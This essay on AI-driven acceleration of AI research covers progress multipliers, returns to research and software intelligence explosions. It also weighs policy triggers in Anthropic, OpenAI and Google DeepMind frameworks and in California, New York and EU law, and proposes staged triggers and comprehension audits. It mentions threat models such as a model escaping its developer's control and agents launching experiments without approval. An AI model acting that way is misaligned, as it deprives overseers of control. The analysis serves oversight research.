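Using researcher uplift in a model that needs a progress multiplier is also a mistake. If Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, algorithmic progress with the same chips would be only 2.1 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula from Redwood Research. Research that would take humans alone 12 years would then take 5.6 years, not the three years found by dividing 12 by four. In a full takeoff model, the error would grow, because each improvement would arrive too early and then speed up the next.

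A subtler error is to treat today's pace as the pace people would manage without AI. The AI Futures Project's model made this assumption until it was corrected in August 2026, and used it to calculate how much effective compute went into each recent gain in capability. The assumption was nearly true when AI helped little.

Suppose people alone would increase a laboratory's effective compute by one step a year, where a step is a tenfold increase. AI makes this 1.25 times as fast, so the laboratory takes 1.25 steps a year, and its models gain 15 points on a capability index. Each step therefore adds 12 points. A modeller who ignores AI's help assumes that the laboratory took only one step and concludes that each step adds 15 points.

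A milestone 60 points away really requires five steps, but the mistaken model puts it at four. The model then includes AI's help in its forecast, with progress at a rate of 1.25 steps a year. It forecasts the milestone in 3.2 years instead of 4 because it counts AI's help twice. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier avoids this double counting if modellers apply it as defined, since its baseline is research without the help of any AI developed after 2024.

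The AI Futures Project listed its correction among "various minor code changes", but the error would not have stayed minor. If AI's contribution is now about 1.7, as METR's estimate implies, a model with the old assumption would put the 60-point milestone at only about 59% of its actual distance.

### Returns to research after full automation

Once AI does all the research, its share of research tasks can't rise any further, but it can keep getting better at them. A takeoff model then needs an estimate of how much research effort each further improvement takes. Forethought studies this in its work on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips.

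The key quantity is the returns to research effort, which researchers call *r*. It is the number of times that AI's research ability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, ability doubles when total effort grows by a factor of only 1.41. AI now supplies the effort, so effort also accumulates twice as fast after each doubling of ability. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long as the last. In general:

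length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Above an *r* of 1, progress speeds up by itself. Below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows unless the laboratory adds chips. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took six months and *r* stayed the same:

| Returns to research (*r*) | Source of the estimate | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
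|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | 0.59 times as long | 15 months |
| 2 | Davidson, 2022 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 1.2 | Davidson, later estimate | 0.89 times as long | 3 years |
| 1 | Dividing line | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | Implied by the AI Futures Model's median in December 2025 | 1.2 times as long | 12 years |

The figure of 4 depends on a rough guess about human-only research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years of it would produce AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that five more would produce a superhuman AI researcher with about five times the effect. Total research effort would grow by half, from 10 to 15 years, which is about 0.6 doublings. AI's effect would grow by 2.3 doublings, giving an *r* of about 4. If the second stage took ten years instead of five, *r* would be 2.3, and the next stage, to a superintelligent AI researcher,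 would take 60 years of human-only research instead of 19.

Davidson's estimates rely mainly on how much less compute newer algorithms need to match older models. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses much of the gain, because a better algorithm may reach abilities that an older one could not reach with any amount of compute. They give the example of chess, where the champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best programs. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for new abilities, but they consider this increase too small. Their argument is reasonable, but it gives little support to any particular higher value of *r* because such gains are hard to measure.

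The AI Futures Project's model estimates takeoff speed partly from how quickly AI's research taste improves. In December 2025, improvements in taste alone were enough to keep progress accelerating in 38% of its simulations. Takeoff could still be fast in the other 62%, because the model also includes growth in computing power.

Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a shortage of computing power the best objection to such an explosion. Some Epoch AI researchers have argued that *r* is near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data. Davidson replies that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than in the industries economists have studied. Even if *r* starts above 1, it should fall as software approaches its limits.

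The value of *r* matters for two calculations from November 2026. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Davidson's simple model also gives about a year, if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. METR's evidence can't confirm that they can, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing and people were still doing part of the research.

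## Which definition suits policy triggers

A trigger is a condition that, once met, requires a company or government to act. A company might have to tighten its security, inform a regulator or stop training a model. Ambiguous wording does more harm in a trigger than in a forecast, because the company that would have to pay for the precautions usually also decides whether it has met the condition.

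### Thresholds in the companies' own policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that commits the company to precautions as its models improve. All three frameworks include triggers for automated AI research.

| Policy | Threshold | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | AI can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Capability |
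| The same policy, July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Effect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025, "High" | AI has as much impact as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Uplift |
| The same framework, "Critical" | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Capability or effect |
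| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025, acceleration | Google has used AI to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Deployment and effect |
| The same framework, automation | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" who improve AI, at about the same cost | Capability |

OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one. Either is enough to meet the threshold, so it also covers a laboratory that speeds up enormously while people still do some of the research. Google's acceleration threshold requires both parts, so a model that could speed up research does not meet it if nobody uses the model. The earlier version, from February 2025, covered AI that "can" be used this way and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The current version gives no number,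 which leaves Google more room to argue about what "substantially" means.

The two thresholds that have numbers are far apart and have different consequences. Under Greenblatt's formulas, AI would have to make researchers about 5.3 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress, and about 34 times as productive to increase it fivefold. OpenAI has committed to halting development at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic's threshold is mainly a deadline for finishing certain precautions.

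### Anthropic's move to a doubling

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a second, higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress, but the company focused on whether AI could replace a junior researcher. That was still the key question in the staff survey behind its February 2026 risk report, which METR criticised for overlooking acceleration short of full automation. By April, Anthropic was using a different standard. The company wrote in its documentation for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, that it was well short of "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace" of its progress.

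The version of the policy that took effect in July has two conditions, as Cotra summarises it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Because the first condition includes what Anthropic *expects*, the trigger can in principle come before the effect. The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR's figure of 1.9 compares a recent gain of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index with an earlier average of about 15. If the baseline were instead the fastest sustained stretch of the earlier period, and that had been 18 points a year, the figure would be only 1.6.

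Read loosely, the second condition requires that the pace has doubled and that AI is a plausible main cause. Read strictly, it requires that AI's contribution alone is enough to double the pace. METR's rounder estimates are that the pace doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. These estimates satisfy the loose reading but not the strict one, because AI alone would have multiplied the pace by only about 1.8.

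On either reading, the trigger would never fire if AI's help only made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

The new doubling threshold fixed a fault in the old test, since faster progress is more closely tied to the danger than the replacement of junior staff is. But it also drew attention away from a test that Anthropic's models might soon have met. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August, substantial numbers of the company's engineers were starting to say AI could replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic had adopted the doubling threshold by April, so it probably wasn't a last-minute change to avoid that result.

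Anthropic still tests whether a model could replace its research staff. In its CoBench test, the model must find the root causes of problems that came up inside the company and that people eventually solved. Anthropic believes a model that scored 85% could fully replace those staff. Its best internal model, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, but Anthropic had removed the problems that model solved reliably, which lowered its score in particular.

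### Three readings of one threshold

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The public version described AI's speed-up of the company's research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) quotes the company's caveat that "we are less confident in this assessment". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the tests revealed little about what the models still couldn't do.

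In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just below two was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions were accurate, but only "roughly two" would have shown a regulator that the threshold was close.

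The next statement came in Anthropic's stock-market filing, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. It disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch on about 2 November that future models might soon reach the threshold but that current ones had not. Anthropic may have mentioned how close it was partly because companies can be liable for misleading investors.

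On 5 November METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had crossed it, relying on METR's findings for both conditions, although Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence that AI was the main cause.

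According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Within a week, Anthropic, METR and Cotra had given three different answers about the threshold, though they broadly agreed about the pace.

### Margins of error and attribution

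Part of the disagreement was about what to do when the threshold lies inside the margin of error. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around its estimate of 1.9 keeps the same proportions as the estimate changes, three reasonable rules trigger at very different points:

| Rule | Central estimate at which the company must act |
|---|---|
| Act when a doubling is nearly certain (the low end of the interval reaches 2) | 2.5 |
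| Act when a doubling is the best guess | 2.0 |
| Act when nobody can rule out a doubling (the high end of the interval reaches 2) | 1.4 |

In August, with a central estimate just below two, Anthropic had easily passed the third rule, narrowly missed the second and fallen well short of the first. The policy, as Cotra summarises it, does not specify which rule applies. The third seems closest to the threshold's purpose, since Anthropic calls the threshold a "potential early warning" and a warning that required near certainty would not be much use.

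Evaluators must also decide which gains to attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump in capability at Mythos. Without that jump, dprkay's version of METR's chart shows progress only 1.63 times as fast as before. An evaluator could therefore honestly conclude that Anthropic is well below its threshold, or that it is at or near it, depending on whether they include the jump.

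It is also unclear how early the warning is. The danger Anthropic considers most relevant is AI-driven research increasing effective compute by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in a year. If algorithmic efficiency normally improves tenfold a year (Epoch AI's best guess) and training compute triples (Kwa's estimate of current growth), effective compute normally grows thirtyfold a year. At twice that pace it grows 30 × 30, or 900-fold, which is just below Anthropic's danger range. If efficiency normally improves only threefold a year, the doubled pace gives 81-fold growth, and the warning comes much earlier. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the normal rate includes both cases.

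### Who decides

Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold. Outside evaluators can contradict it, but they need its permission to see the evidence. METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its November assessment, but Anthropic controlled which evidence the public could read. METR stated when it published the summary of its earlier evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that the evaluation was not meant to check compliance with any Anthropic policy. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

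Anthropic has an incentive to conclude that it has not reached the threshold, because it plans to finish several demanding precautions by the time it does. They include ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, complete logs of critical development work, which AI would search for problems, and internal teams that find more ways around its safeguards than its outside bug hunters do. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic is not close to completing all of these precautions, and that they would not be enough even if it did.

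Anthropic's business plan supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as saying that the plan centres on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

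None of this shows that Anthropic reached its August conclusion in bad faith. It gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible, which a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to do. But the next company might be less open. Mowshowitz expects leading laboratories to change or work around a threshold if they cross it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions voluntarily if a model is obviously dangerous. He would like them to honour thresholds even when they think the case should not count, though he accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax rules, or they will never write strict ones.

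### How the three kinds compare

Anthropic's record makes it possible to check roughly when different triggers would have come into force at one laboratory.

| Possible trigger | Kind | When Anthropic met it |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes half of merged code | Deployment | About October 2025 |
| AI writes 80% of merged code | Deployment | By May 2026 |
| AI leads a quarter of research work | Deployment | By August 2026 |
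| Progress is twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Effect | By July 2026, by November 2026 or not yet, depending on who judges |
| AI scores 85% on CoBench | Capability | Not by July 2026 |

The capability trigger comes last here, even though a system has to be able to do the work before it can speed anything up. A system can speed up research with only some of a researcher's abilities, while the 85% mark stands for all of them. Policymakers who want an early warning from a capability test therefore have to test for partial abilities, such as carrying out a well-defined research project that lasts several days.

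This kind of test can give the most time to act, because a laboratory can run it before most of its staff start using the model. Anthropic already reviews new models before wide internal use, and it first gave Model 2 to a limited group under tighter controls. But the review is short, consists mostly of senior staff discussions and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Outsiders could run the tests themselves if they had access.

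A company could avoid a capability trigger without lying if it gave the model poor tools or set a very high pass mark. False alarms would also be common. Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at designing experiments on TasteVal, yet Anthropic does not consider it close to replacing researchers.

Deployment triggers are the easiest to audit, since code records and agent logs already exist, but a company can relabel work without changing it. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90%, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At least 64% of the work is therefore collaboration, the level just below leading. If a law restricted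 work that AI leads, a laboratory could have a person approve the plan halfway through and classify the task as collaboration.

A list of what agents may do without approval is harder to relabel. An auditor can have an agent try to start a million-dollar experiment without a person's consent and see whether it succeeds. A company can also reverse such permissions quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra in August 2026. For this reason, some proposals act directly on deployment. Bodkin and colleagues cite one from Lifland and others that would cap the computing power used for capabilities research and require a delay before a laboratory could use a new model in its own research.

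The main drawback of deployment triggers is that they can apply to harmless use. A laboratory whose agents write nearly all its code may do research no faster than before, and restricting it would achieve little.

Effect triggers avoid that problem, but they come late. Kwa thinks the uplift of about 3.5 needed to set off Anthropic's trigger would basically require automating more than 90% of coding. By then staff may have stopped doing much of the work themselves, which would make it harder to take back from AI. If Cotra's higher figure of about 10 is right, the trigger would fire even later.

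Confirmation takes more time. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. At 29 points a year, the company's models would have gained about nine points in that time, as much as they used to gain in seven months. The time left to act is:

time left = time from the event to the danger − time needed to confirm the event

Sixteen weeks of checking would leave about eight months if the danger came a year after the doubling, but almost no time if it came four months after.

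Effect triggers can also produce false alarms. A trigger based on the observed pace alone would have come very close to firing in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, although AI was doing little of the research. Requiring evidence that AI caused the acceleration prevents this, but makes it easy for a company to avoid the trigger by crediting new chips, new staff or a lucky discovery instead. The data needed to contradict such a claim are usually confidential.

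### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

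The law defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and by how the harm comes about, for example through weapons development or a model escaping its developer's control. It does not list faster research, so a laboratory that doubled its pace of research would have to report this only if it judged that the speed-up contributed to a listed risk or if its own framework required it.

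SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework or for making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Whether "attributable" is read strictly or loosely could therefore matter in court. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to write vaguer thresholds.

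New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Research can accelerate without anything going wrong on a particular day, so an acceleration is not an incident in the ordinary sense, and a shorter deadline for incidents does not ensure that developers report it.

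The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a capability trigger. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk by what their models can do, and decide in advance which safeguards each level requires. The code lists automated AI research among the capabilities they should consider. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so a model kept for internal research may fall outside them.

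This gap already matters, since Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2, its most capable model in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules tied to public release miss the risks of automated research, and that recent serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that were not publicly available.

### What companies should disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on agent use, productivity and training loss, but none of these laws sets a pace of research at which the companies would have to act. Where figures are too sensitive to publish, companies could report them confidentially to governments, as Chan and colleagues suggest. This could have helped with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, because a regulator could have read it without sharing it with competitors.

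Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the evidence once, but a trigger requires it regularly. At minimum, a regulator would need the inputs to an effect estimate: scores for unreleased models, the date each became available to staff, and the growth of training compute, experimental compute and headcount. Access dates matter because staff can use a model to help build the next one even if the public never sees it. With these records, the regulator could repeat METR's benchmark calculation every quarter instead of waiting for a special investigation.

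### Staged triggers

Each kind of trigger is weakest where another is strong, so a policy could use all three in sequence. One version might be:

| Stage | Condition | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In tests before wide internal use, a model completes research projects of several days | Inform the regulator, keep full records and give outside evaluators access |
| Deployment | Agents may change training code or launch large experiments without approval | Let auditors check permissions, and show that it can withdraw them within a week |
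| Effect | Outside evaluators cannot rule out that AI has doubled the pace of progress | Delay the use of new models in research until outsiders have reviewed the safeguards |

The early conditions produce more false alarms, so they trigger only light duties. Keeping records for a model that turns out not to speed up research wastes little effort. The last condition triggers heavy duties, but by then there is evidence of actual acceleration, and records from the earlier stages make that acceleration faster to confirm.

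Suppose that a laboratory needs nine months to improve its security. A capable model arrives in January, AI has doubled the pace of progress by June, and a dangerous acceleration would begin the following January. If outsiders take four months to confirm the doubling, a laboratory that relies only on an effect trigger gets its first warning in October, three months before the danger. With a capability trigger, it gets the warning when the model arrives, twelve months before the danger. That is enough time to improve its security, though the laboratory could still ignore the warning.

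Each condition should also impose its own duties, whether or not the others have been met. At Anthropic, progress may have doubled while the company still judged that AI could not replace its researchers. If the law had required a capability finding before any review of the pace of progress, that review would not have happened.

The strongest objection is that nobody knows what level of automation is dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of the proposed metrics would indicate excessive risk. They find that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which both publish automation metrics, has proposed levels at which it would limit its work. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers doubted that anyone could draw effective red lines for it, and one worried that the more concrete a line became, the less it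 would relate to the actual danger.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by measuring whether people still understand the research. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and question the staff responsible for it as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff must explain the design and how the code behaves without help from AI. They need not explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can do that reliably. If they fail, they must stop developing that work and any release that depends on it until they have corrected the failure. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions.

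Such audits would fit well in the deployment stage, since they could reveal whether a person who approves an AI's work knows what they are approving. They would not replace an effect trigger, because a small team that understood every change could still make progress five times as fast as before, and much of the danger comes from the pace itself. The auditors would also still have to choose a level, in this case how much understanding is enough.

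The objection is weaker against the first two stages than against the third. Legislators can require companies to keep records or admit an auditor without knowing the dangerous level, as long as the information is worth the modest effort. A rule that delays research does need a defensible number, and a doubling is partly arbitrary, because nobody has shown that a factor of 2 is dangerous and 1.8 is safe. Legislators could set a provisional number and have it revised as evidence accumulates, but not by the company whose models are approaching the limit.
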